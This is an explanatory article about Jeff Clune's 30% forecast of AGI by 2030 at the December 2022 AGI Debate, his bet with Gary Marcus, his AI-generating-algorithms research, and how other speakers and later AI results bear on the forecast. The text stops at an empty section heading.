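# Jeff Clune's forecast of AGI by 2030 at the December 2022 AGI Debate

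## What did Jeff Clune predict at the AGI Debate?

Jeff Clune is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. On 23 December 2022, at an online event called the AGI Debate, he put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 at 30%. AGI usually means AI with broad, human-like competence, rather than skill at a single task such as chess. Clune defined it as AI able to do more than half of economically valuable human work. The moderator, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the field's direction, replied that he would take the bet.

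The debate was the third in a series run by Montreal.AI, an organisation headed by Vincent Boucher. In the first, in December 2019, Marcus debated the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio; a year later a larger group discussed how to move the field forward, as Montreal.AI records on its page *AI DEBATE 3*. Boucher and Marcus brought together sixteen speakers for the third, which took place entirely online, according to Stevenson (2023) of City, University of London. The programme, which the blog New Savanna reprinted in *AI DEBATE 3* (2023), had five panels: cognition and neuroscience, common sense, architecture, ethics and morality, and policy. The linguist Noam Chomsky spoke first. Clune spoke in the architecture panel, which covered how to build the next systems.

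OpenAI had released ChatGPT about three weeks before the debate, and speakers brought it up repeatedly. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. OpenAI had improved its earlier models, from GPT-1 to GPT-3, largely by scaling, which means using more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) with broadly the same method. Much of the debate was about how far scaling would take AI.

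According to his CV, Clune led a research team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022. By the time of the debate, he was an associate professor at the University of British Columbia and a faculty member of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. The CV also lists a senior post in 2015 and 2016 at Geometric Intelligence, the start-up that Marcus, his opponent in the bet, founded and ran until Uber bought it.

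### The wording of the forecast

The fullest version of the prediction comes from Tiernan Ray, who covered the debate for the technology news site ZDNet. New Savanna reproduced the passage within days, in *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3* (2022). Ray paraphrases the 30% figure and the date but quotes the definition of AGI as AI "capable of doing more than 50% of economically valuable human work". Clune thought researchers could get there "within the current paradigm". He warned at the end of his talk that "we are not ready."

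VentureBeat also reported the 30% chance of AGI by 2030 but left out the definition, so readers could apply the figure to their own idea of AGI. Clune thought current deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) would be enough "with some key enhancements", a qualification that VentureBeat included and Ray missed. This is a weaker claim than "no new paradigm", since people can disagree about when an enhancement becomes a new paradigm. He presumably meant enhancements from his own research programme on AI-generating algorithms, systems that search automatically for better AI designs. VentureBeat also gave a longer version of his warning, in which he doubted that either the scientific community or society was ready for AGI "arriving that soon".

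Marcus (2022), the debate's moderator, gave the shortest version in *An epic AI Debate*. He wrote only that Clune thought "we might get there, by 2030", omitting the definition and the 70% chance Clune gave of not getting there by then. In the same post, Marcus praised Ray's 8,000-word report for coming close to capturing everything the speakers said. Marcus was the other party to the bet, and he raised no objection to Ray's account of it.

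Clune discussed the forecast again in March 2023 on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning hosted by Robin Ranjit Singh Chauhan. Asked whether he had once predicted a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, he agreed that he had, in December. He then restated the definition as AI doing half "of the work that got paid for in 2023". His answers confirm the 30% figure and the outline of the definition, but the two versions of the definition differ in ways that could decide who was right.

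### What would count as half of human work

Clune's test resembles that of his former employer, OpenAI, whose 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has since published new principles that emphasize AGI less, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Both definitions require AI to do about half of valuable work, but OpenAI's is harder to meet. For example, a translation program might produce drafts as good as an average paid translator's but need an editor to start it and check difficult passages. Under Clune's definition, translation could then count as work AI can do. Under OpenAI's it would not, because the program neither outperforms the translator nor runs with much autonomy. If both definitions measure work the same way, any system that meets OpenAI's also meets Clune's, but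 a system can meet Clune's without meeting OpenAI's. A 30% chance of AGI under Clune's definition therefore means at most a 30% chance under OpenAI's, and possibly much less.

Clune named a percentage of work but didn't say how to measure work. In a hypothetical firm whose staff do twenty kinds of task, AI can do twelve, or 60%. Those twelve take up 45% of the staff's hours but account for 55% of the wage bill, because they are the better-paid desk tasks. This firm has crossed Clune's threshold if work is measured by tasks or wages, but not if it is measured by hours. If the unit is the whole job, the percentage may be zero, because every employee might still have something to do that the AI can't.

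Whether physical work counts matters even more. Read literally, the definition includes it, since bricklaying and nursing are economically valuable human work. If physical work makes up a share *s* of the total and robots can do none of it, AI must do more than 0.5/(1 − *s*) of everything else. That threshold rises from 50% to about 63% if *s* is 20%, and to about 83% if *s* is 40%. Once physical work reaches half of the total, software progress alone cannot satisfy the definition. The definition is far easier to meet if it counts only work done at a computer.

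At the debate Clune said "capable of doing", which is a claim about what the technology could do, but later, on the podcast, he spoke of AI "doing" the work, which suggests that employers have handed it over. Years can pass between the two, because firms reorganise slowly, some professions require a licensed human, and a system that can do a job may cost more than the person who does it now. Tests of AI systems on realistic tasks provide evidence about capability, while surveys of employers and records of use provide evidence about adoption. Capability is the better reading of the forecast because Marcus was answering the debate wording, but Clune did not always distinguish the two.

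The podcast version clarifies that the test covers only paid work, which leaves out housework and most care of children and the elderly. It also fixes the comparison at the work of 2023. Without a fixed year, people would shift to other tasks as AI took over some of theirs, and AI might never reach half of whatever humans were doing at the time.

The deadline is also vague, since "by 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Ray uses the phrase "AGI in 2030" when writing about Marcus taking the bet, which fits the later date, but the wording is Ray's. If Clune's 30% covers the eight years to the end of 2030, and the chance is the same in each year, then the chance of AGI by the start of 2030 is 1 − 0.7^(7/8), or about 27%. It would be lower if he expected progress to speed up, since more of the 30% would then fall in the last year.

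### The bet

Clune had stated a probability without offering a bet, and Marcus treated it as betting odds. This was a natural step, because someone who gives an event a 30% chance should be indifferent between the two sides of a bet at matching odds. Clune would stake $30 against Marcus's $70. If AGI arrived in time, Clune would win the $70; otherwise, Marcus would win the $30.

Write *p* for the true chance of AGI by the deadline. Marcus's average gain in dollars is then

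30(1 − *p*) − 70*p* = 30 − 100*p*,

which is positive only when *p* is below 0.3. If Marcus thought the chance was 25%, he would expect to gain $5. If he thought it was 2%, he would expect $28. "I'll take your bet" is the right answer in both cases, so the reply shows that Marcus put the chance somewhere under 30% and nothing more precise than that. At even money, with $50 from each side, it would show still less: anyone who put the chance below one half should accept, while Clune, by his own number, would lose $20 on average.

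Both sides of a bet can expect a profit only if the odds lie between their two probabilities. If Marcus's figure had been 10%, and Clune had staked $20 against Marcus's $80, each man would have expected to gain $10 by his own estimate.

AGI by the deadline would be three times as likely on Clune's 30% forecast as on the invented 10% forecast, so it would be strong evidence for his. No AGI by then would be only about 1.3 times as likely on the 10% forecast (0.9 divided by 0.7), so it would be weak evidence against his. Clune himself thought this the likelier result, and if 2030 passes without AGI, that alone will not show that 30% was foolish.

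New Savanna put the exchange under the heading "The bet is on", but neither man seems to have published any terms. There are no known stakes or odds, and no known judge to decide what counts as half of human work. In June, Marcus had publicly offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI by 2029 with explicit conditions (Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). He later agreed written criteria, stakes and a panel of judges with the policy researcher Miles Brundage (Marcus and Brundage, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*). By comparison, the exchange with Clune looks more like a moderator's passing remark than a formal bet.

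### What Clune thought should follow

Clune spoke again in the ethics panel, arguing that programmers should not give machines explicit values, although he thought that AI's values had to match human ones and that the stakes "couldn't be higher". Ray reports two reasons. First, Clune expected learned systems to far outperform hand-coded ones, and he expected society to adopt the most powerful AI available, regardless of what AI's makers had intended for weaker systems. Second, he thought that nobody knows how to write ethics as a program. His example was Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules whose failures drive the plots of Asimov's robot stories.

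Clune instead proposed reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people judge a system's outputs and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. OpenAI had used this method to train ChatGPT. Clune wanted the feedback to continue indefinitely and to include debates and hard cases as well as simple examples.

Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, gave the opposite answer. She argued that values do not come "just by looking at data" and that a system needs rules as well as data from humans. She favoured a neurosymbolic approach, which combines neural networks with explicit logic or structured knowledge. She granted that hard-coding values might prove impossible, but said that at some point people must be able to see the values from outside the system.

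Rossi and Clune were closer than their "no" and "yes" suggest, since both wanted to learn from people and neither trusted a fixed list of rules. They disagreed over whether people need to be able to inspect what a system has learned. A model trained on feedback may behave well in every case anyone has tried, while its makers still cannot state what it has learned. Rossi wanted rules to close that gap. Clune's point about competition does not answer her, because people may well adopt the strongest system, but that does not ensure its values will be good. His second point is a stronger objection to her position, because she too would have to find rules that work in real cases. David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson project, sided mostly with Rossi. He argued that people have to agree on the values beforehand, because a system that can explain a horrible decision afterwards has still made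 it.

Large language models were becoming easier to train, and Clune worried most about what would happen when unscrupulous people made AGI, even if others had worked out how to teach it values. Marcus reported that Clune counted misuse among "the most important questions facing humanity".

At the end of the night, Marcus gave each speaker thirty seconds to advise students. Clune began, "AGI is coming soon," without giving a probability. This sounds more certain than his forecast of a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, though "soon" may extend past 2030, and even a 30% chance of something so large is reason enough to prepare. He told AI researchers to work on methods that AGI was likely to incorporate, such as meta-learning, in which a training process itself produces better ways of learning. For everyone else, he thought the most important questions were about governance: what the "playbook" should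 be when someone develops AGI, who gets to decide it, and how to get the whole planet to agree.

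## Why did Clune expect AGI so soon, and what has he said since?

Clune gave his forecast at the end of a talk called "AI-generating algorithms: the fastest path to AGI". Most of the argument came from *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), which described two ways to build general AI. People can design it part by part, or they can write an algorithm that searches for it, which he called an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA. In 2019 he thought the search would probably produce general AI first, but he had "high uncertainty" about that and gave no date.

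### From hand-built parts to automated search

Clune called part-by-part design the manual path, and thought most of the field was on it without saying so. Researchers on this path first have to find the components of intelligence, such as ways to store memories, direct attention or explore unfamiliar places, and then combine them. He listed more than fifty candidates and called the list "very partial". The most ambitious projects had combined roughly six to thirteen components, while general AI might need dozens or hundreds. A component that works well with some others may also fail with the rest, and fifty components make 1,225 pairs in which one could interfere with the other. Clune thought the job might take an effort like the Apollo programme, whereas scientists are mostly rewarded for working in small teams and publishing a few papers a year.

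His next premise was that learned solutions had repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. Programmers first tried to write computer vision by hand, with poor results. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From about 2012, with enough data and computing power, neural networks learned the whole task and did it better. Clune saw the same sequence in speech recognition and translation. By 2019 it had begun in the design of networks themselves, where an automated search had produced the best classifier on ImageNet, a heavily studied image benchmark. He expected the pattern to continue until learned solutions replaced the hand-designed parts of machine learning itself.

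The weak point in this extrapolation is that general intelligence has no score to guide the search. In computer vision, researchers could guide it by counting correctly labelled images. Clune accepted that even a good score for general intelligence would help little early on, because nobody could breed humans from bacteria by selecting the bacteria that did best on IQ tests. The trend had also not reached the most discussed AI systems of December 2022. ChatGPT ran on the transformer, an architecture that human researchers had designed in 2017. Clune had allowed for this in 2019, when he expected the manual path to produce the better systems "in the near to middle term", but his 2030 forecast falls within that period.

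The search he proposed has three "pillars". One is to search for architectures. A program proposes ways of wiring a network, trains the results and keeps the designs that learn best. Another is to search for learning algorithms through meta-learning, in which an outer loop trains a network on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. One such method, MAML, looks for starting weights from which a network can master any task in a family after a little training. Clune and his colleagues used meta-learning to reduce how much a network overwrites old skills as it learns a sequence of 600 tasks.

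The remaining pillar is to generate the training environments. Clune's example was POET, a program he and colleagues had built. It pairs simulated walking robots with obstacle courses. When a robot does well enough on its course, POET copies the course and changes it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the existing robots, and the best of them starts training there. POET often replaces a robot stuck on one course with one that learned its skills on another.

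Clune thought generating environments was the hardest and least studied part of the programme, and at the debate he called it the most important. A system can't learn what its environment doesn't contain, so playing Go against itself forever will never teach it to drive or write poetry. POET had the same limit, since it could only make obstacle courses. A more general version would need some measure of which new environments are worth creating. Clune had a few ideas, but wrote in 2019 that he did "not have an answer".

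### What evolution proves

Clune argued at the debate that such a search can work because the "very expensive and inefficient algorithm of Darwinian evolution" had already produced the human mind, VentureBeat reported. In the 2019 paper he went further and called automated search the only approach "that we are certain can work".

This is good evidence that a simple search can produce intelligence, but it doesn't show how soon. Suppose evolution used the equivalent of *C* computations, better algorithms can cut that by a factor of *k*, and researchers can run *B* computations by 2030. The search then succeeds in time only if *C*/*k* is no greater than *B*. Evolution shows that *C* is finite, but Clune called it "unfathomable", and nobody knows *k*. He predicted savings of several orders of magnitude, but he also wrote that how much computation an AI-GA needs was an open question, and that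 the shortage of computing power gave the manual path an advantage.

There is also a selection effect, because people can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. They would see the same thing whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in a billion. Clune hoped that AI-GAs would one day help show how likely intelligence is to emerge, so he regarded that question as unsettled too.

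### The shortcut through human data

At the debate Clune added a fourth pillar, "leveraging human data". The summary of an interview he gave less than three weeks earlier, TWIML AI's *Accelerating Intelligence with AI-Generating Algorithms with Jeff Clune* (2022), lists only the original three. In 2019 he had already suggested letting the environment generator draw on textbooks and YouTube, but by 2022 he had a large experiment to point to.

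*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes that experiment, in which Clune and his team at OpenAI trained a neural network to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools, by having it imitate online videos. The videos showed what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. The team therefore paid contractors to play while software recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train a second network to label the key presses. This network used the frames before and after each action, which made the action much easier to guess. For example, if a character leaves the ground, the player has just pressed "jump". The network labelled 90.6% of key presses correctly in recordings not used in its training.

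The team ran the labeller over about 70,000 hours of online video, or about eight years' worth. A second network, with half a billion parameters, learned from these labels to predict a player's next action from past frames alone. Training it took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. The human labels were cheap by comparison. Further tests suggested that about 100 hours of contractor play, costing around $2,000, would have been enough.

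Imitation alone produced a weak player that made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, against 5.44 for the contractors. The team then trained a smaller version further, first on videos of the early game and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to make one. Given ten minutes, the network made one in 2.5% of games, compared with 12% for humans, but it collected diamonds slightly more often. A network that began reinforcement learning without first training on videos earned almost no reward.

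The game's first task, collecting a log, shows why. A player has to attack a tree for 60 consecutive steps. An agent that attacks at random half the time has a 1 in 2^60 chance of doing this on any given try, or about one in a billion billion. At the game's 20 actions a second, it would take 3.7 billion years on average to get its first log. An agent trained on human play already tends to hit trees, and reinforcement learning can build on that. If human data can replace the slowest part of the search in other fields too, AGI could arrive much sooner than the history of evolution suggests. On TalkRL, three months after the debate, Clune said that putting a system like GPT inside an AI-GA might save "maybe even decades".

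Clune acknowledged on the podcast that the shortcut has limits. Nobody has recorded a cure for cancer, so a system would probably have to run experiments and learn from them to find one, and for that it would still need the rest of his programme. VPT did not test that programme, since the researchers chose the game, designed the training pipeline and set the reward for each item by hand. Their result is good evidence that human data can shorten a search, at least where plenty of recordings exist, but little evidence about whether an algorithm can invent its own architectures or environments.

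Clune did not derive the 30% figure in the talk as reported. He gave reasons to think that AGI was possible and closer than it had seemed, but those reasons would fit 10% or 60% about as well. A derivation would need estimates of how far human data reduces the searching needed, how much computing power researchers will have by 2030 and how many "key enhancements" are still missing, and neither Ray nor VentureBeat reports any. The 30% is best read as an informed researcher's judgement.

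### What the programme has produced since

Clune's group has since published two prominent attempts to automate AI research. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding program that rewrites itself. It appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also spoke at the debate, had earlier proposed a "Gödel machine" that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) used tests instead.

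They started with one simple agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. The chosen agent examines its own test logs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one.

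After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements included more precise file editing and making several attempts before choosing the best. When the researchers kept the agent that wrote the changes fixed, progress soon tapered off, so the self-improvement seems to have mattered. The evolved code also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search, solve 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 19% with the original agent's code.

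These gains are large, but the starting agent was deliberately basic. The best evolved agent roughly matched the best open-source, human-designed agent on SWE-bench and scored below the best closed-source ones. Choosing the winner on a small test also inflates its score. The Polyglot winner scored 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench scores also come from a subset of that benchmark. A single run took about two weeks.

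The main limitation for Clune's argument is that the agent rewrote its tools and routines but never changed the underlying language model. It also could not alter the rules for choosing parents. Later work has loosened some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, a follow-up that Clune co-wrote, also makes the self-modification procedure editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides the search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a whole.

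The other project, The AI Scientist, is an attempt to automate a machine learning study from start to finish. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system proposes ideas, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the experiments, drafts a paper and reviews it. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33 on average, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

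The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, an average of about two in three ordinary papers would get in, and at least one of the three would get in 97% of the time. The system's one acceptance in three therefore shows that it could produce a passable workshop paper, but not that it could do so reliably. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

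Clune said in UBC's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) that this was the first time AI had been shown to go through the entire research process "on its own". No human edited the papers, but people selected the most promising outputs at each stage. Lu and colleagues reply that the same papers would have emerged without this filtering, only at greater cost. That is a fair point about the papers, but knowing which results are worth submitting is also part of a researcher's job.

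Both projects depend on large language models, which fits Clune's argument after he added human data to it. He told TalkRL that GPT alone would not be enough, but that GPT inside an AI-GA might be. The jump from 19% to 59.5% with the same model is the best evidence for this, because it shows how much an automated search can improve results without changing the network. But neither project comes close to starting from scratch, and neither has found a better architecture or learning algorithm for the language models it uses. The AI Scientist's papers also improved as newer models came out, according to the team's automated reviewer, so part of its progress came from companies improving their models by other means.

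Clune's 2019 argument is hard to count evidence against. He wrote that if the manual path needed only a few simple principles, with everything else learned, it would look more like an AI-GA and would "validate" that approach. Large language models could be described this way. Their success makes AGI by 2030 more plausible, but it doesn't show that Clune's route is faster.

### Later statements about timing

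In March 2023, Clune said on TalkRL that he might be "a little bit more aggressive now" but would stick with a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. Moments later he said that AI would "probably" meet his definition at about that date, which sounds like more than 30%, and he did not reconcile the two. He also said that dates now depended heavily on definitions. He expected AGI later if it had to be better than humans at everything they do, but he did not say when.

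The New Yorker also quoted him in 2023, in an article that a blog reposted as *can we stop singularity*. He thought a world with "laws against doing machine learning" would be very strange, and the intrusion needed to enforce them seemed "dystopian" to him. He also recalled that five years earlier, saying he believed human-level AI was possible had been risky for his career, but neither remark gives a date for AGI. In 2024 he co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper in *Science*, but its concern about catastrophe is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

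When The AI Scientist appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, Clune said he hoped to see whole communities of AI agents building on their own discoveries, which he said would bring "the next major scientific revolution" (UBC, *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research*, 2026). He said this would take "additional research" but gave no year or probability.

By then Clune also had a commercial interest in the subject. His CV lists him as a co-founder of Recursive from January 2026. The company aims to build self-improving AI, so it benefits if investors and recruits think such systems are close. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about his optimism in 2026, but not about the 30% forecast, which he made three years before the company existed.

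## How did the other speakers differ?

Few speakers at the debate disputed Clune's date directly. They disagreed, with him and with each other, about when AGI will arrive, whether the current paradigm can reach it, and whether we can learn anything about the human mind from language models. Ben Goertzel, who helped coin the term AGI, thought systems able to "leap beyond their training" might be only a few years away, but he didn't expect deep learning to produce them. Noam Chomsky spoke about minds, and his remarks don't settle whether a machine could do half of human work.

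Clune's 30% is the only probability with a date in the published accounts. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, called the timeline uncertain and said that government preparation "needed to start yesterday". The economist Erik Brynjolfsson questioned the goal of taking over human work, because he thought machines that replace people do far less for living standards than machines that help them do new things. If Daedalus had built robots to do every job in ancient Greece, he said, the Greeks would have had leisure but not a particularly high standard of living. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist, worried most about targeted misinformation, and Anja Kaspersen of the Carnegie Council worried about who would hold power over AI.

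The speakers argued mostly about the current paradigm. Marcus counted only Clune and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a deep learning pioneer, as notably more optimistic about it than the rest. Schmidhuber said that the tools for AGI already existed and that someone had to put them together. When Francesca Rossi asked why current systems still lacked the abilities he described, he answered that the reason was mostly the amount of computation required. This answer is hard to test, because he can attribute any remaining failure to too little computing power.

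### Why stop scaling?

Clune opened the discussion after the architecture talks by asking why researchers should now stop and add more structure. He said each GPT model seemed to have fewer flaws than the one before, and he credited the fixes to "the same playbook, just scaled up", according to *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3*.

Dileep George, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at DeepMind, didn't accept that the flaws were fewer. He agreed that the systems were improving but said that many algorithms improve with scale, so what matters is how efficiently they improve. Suppose a model's error rate falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is the computation used to train it. Halving the errors then takes 2^(1/*a*) times as much computation, which is 4 times as much if *a* is 0.5 but about a million times as much if *a* is 0.05. Clune's pattern would appear in both cases, but errors would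 become rare with a feasible amount of computation only in the first.

George had made a related point earlier with airships. He gave the audience the dates of the first aeroplane flight (1903) and the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), then asked them to guess when the Hindenburg burned. It was 1937, later than most people expect. Airships kept getting bigger and better long after the aeroplanes that would replace them had arrived, so steady progress doesn't show that a technology will win. But the analogy gives no way to know in advance which technology is the airship, and deep learning might be the aeroplane.

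Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in AI, attacked Clune's premise. She said that ChatGPT was no larger than the biggest GPT-3 model and that OpenAI had trained it with a huge amount of human feedback, at a rumoured cost of more than $10 million, so the latest improvement came from more manual data rather than more scale. This is a good reply to his "just scaled up" premise but a weaker one to his forecast, because training on human feedback is still deep learning and he had made human data one of his pillars. From 2024, AI companies used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. This has been the main advance since the debate, and it is also a new training method within deep learning.

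Choi also objected that nobody knows how many unusual cases AI would have to handle to count as AGI. She suspected these cases were "a much bigger monster than we expect". A system can improve on every test its makers devise and still fail on cases they didn't anticipate.

Marcus warned of "premature closure", in which a field settles on an answer that seems to work but is wrong. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere For AI, had just explained how that could happen. Neural networks lacked suitable hardware for decades, until chips made for video games turned out to suit them. The industry has since specialised its chips for neural networks, so a rival idea may now look bad only because it runs badly on them. If Hooker is right, the success of scaling is weaker evidence than it looks, because competing ideas were never fairly tested. But even if the current paradigm is a poor use of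 research money, it could still reach AGI by 2030.

### Marcus's four gaps

Marcus said at the debate that deep learning lacked abstraction, reasoning, compositionality and factuality. In *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place*, a 2023 version of his slides, he wrote that humans reason about the world, whereas current systems "have to hope for the best". He added that humans understand a whole from its parts, which he called compositionality, and keep a fairly reliable model of the world, while language models frequently make things up.

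Reasoning has changed most, but Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard thought AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. Such a proof needs hundreds of steps, and language models tend to fill gaps with plausible padding. If each of 300 steps has a 99% chance of being sound, the whole proof has only about a 5% chance.

AI systems overcame this obstacle within months. On 8 September, OpenAI's mathematicians announced that 10,000 autonomous AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", which resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, according to Quanta Magazine. In October OpenAI released hundreds more results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to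 solve even approximately.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is, roughly, that prime numbers stray from their expected frequency no more than they would by chance. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. Aaronson (2026) describes both in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

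The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it within a day. They isolated the statement of the hypothesis, used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and ran the proof through several checkers written in different languages.

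Checking also helps with Buzzard's problem. If Lean rejects each bad step, the model can try again, and 300 steps, each with a 99% success rate, take about 303 attempts on average. Goertzel had said at the debate that a fact-checker might stop ChatGPT from talking obvious nonsense but would not make it generalise like a human mind. A checker can only reject steps, so the new mathematics had to come from the models and the people working with them, which is strong evidence against Goertzel's view, at least within mathematics.

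There is less evidence on compositionality and abstraction. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that within three years image generators would correctly draw scenes such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, which models then garbled. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), he reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o had done it. This fits Clune's side of the scaling exchange, but the bet used only five prompts, which is a small test of whether a model understands how parts make up a whole.

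Marcus's complaint about factuality remains his best supported, although models have improved. He said in his slides that language models could not consult sources such as Wikipedia, but chatbots now routinely search the web. They still state falsehoods with confidence, partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right still raises the expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed setting a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, so that a guess raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. If *t* is 75%, a mistake loses three points.

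OpenAI reported the same year that, on a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini gave wrong answers 75% of the time and almost never declined to answer. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, was right about as often but declined to answer half the questions, which cut its wrong answers to 26%. Both models are old by now, but tests that count only right answers still reward guessing.

Mathematics in 2026 offers a more recent comparison. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. The Unique Games paper had a certificate, but its prose was still unreliable. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found its citations "often irrelevant and confusing". AI can now reason its way to famous theorems, but people still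 can't trust what it writes when nothing checks it.

### Did symbolic methods win after all?

Other speakers at the debate broadly agreed with Marcus on how to fix these flaws. Artur d'Avila Garcez of City, University of London argued for neurosymbolic AI. Rossi described an architecture in which fast learned solvers hand unfamiliar problems to slower, more symbolic ones. David Ferrucci's company used machine learning to generate hypotheses and an automated reasoner to test them. Ferrucci's design looks prescient, because language models are used with Lean in much the same way, with the model proposing proofs and Lean checking them.

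Marcus has made this case with growing confidence. In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that companies that had long dismissed hybrid systems had ended up building them, since their models now write and run ordinary code. In the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he extended the point to the "harness", the conventional software that runs a model's tools and manages its work, which he regards as symbolic AI under another name. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026) called such hybrids a stronger starting point than language models alone.

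Marcus made a similar argument about the Riemann proof. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had done it alone. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and they had relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an astonishing feat that did not carry over to much else.

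The point about human guidance is only partly right. In the announcement reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge takes credit for steering the work to the right setting but writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Guidance explains even less about OpenAI's October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta* report that most of them came from a single prompt. Marcus also called the proof inelegant because it ran to 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this number a joke and put the true length at about 60,000 pages, which is still too long to be elegant.

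Marcus's point about verification is much stronger. In 2024 he predicted that methods that depend on checking would help mathematics more than other fields. A negotiator or a nurse has no program that rejects each bad step, so success in mathematics may not spread to most paid work. He was less far-sighted about the theorem itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. Many others also failed to foresee the result. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was still 2035.

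Critics reply that Marcus has changed his standard, from calling language models the wrong approach to claiming victory whenever one of them uses a calculator. That isn't quite fair, because he wrote in 2018 that researchers should keep deep learning as one tool among many. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has a deeper objection. His "bitter lesson" is that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat those built on human knowledge, and he told Nature that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The proof assistant Lean fits neither side neatly. People wrote it by hand, as Marcus would like, but it contains no advice on how to find a proof, which Sutton would leave to learning.

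In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue against the claim that scaling is all AI needs. AI's reliance on tools and checkers is evidence against that claim, but much weaker evidence against Clune's forecast, because his definition of AGI depends on what AI can do, not how it is built, and he had allowed for "key enhancements". If language models with proof checkers and code interpreters could do half of human work, Marcus would lose the bet, even though he could say that hybrid systems had succeeded.

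### Chomsky's impossible languages

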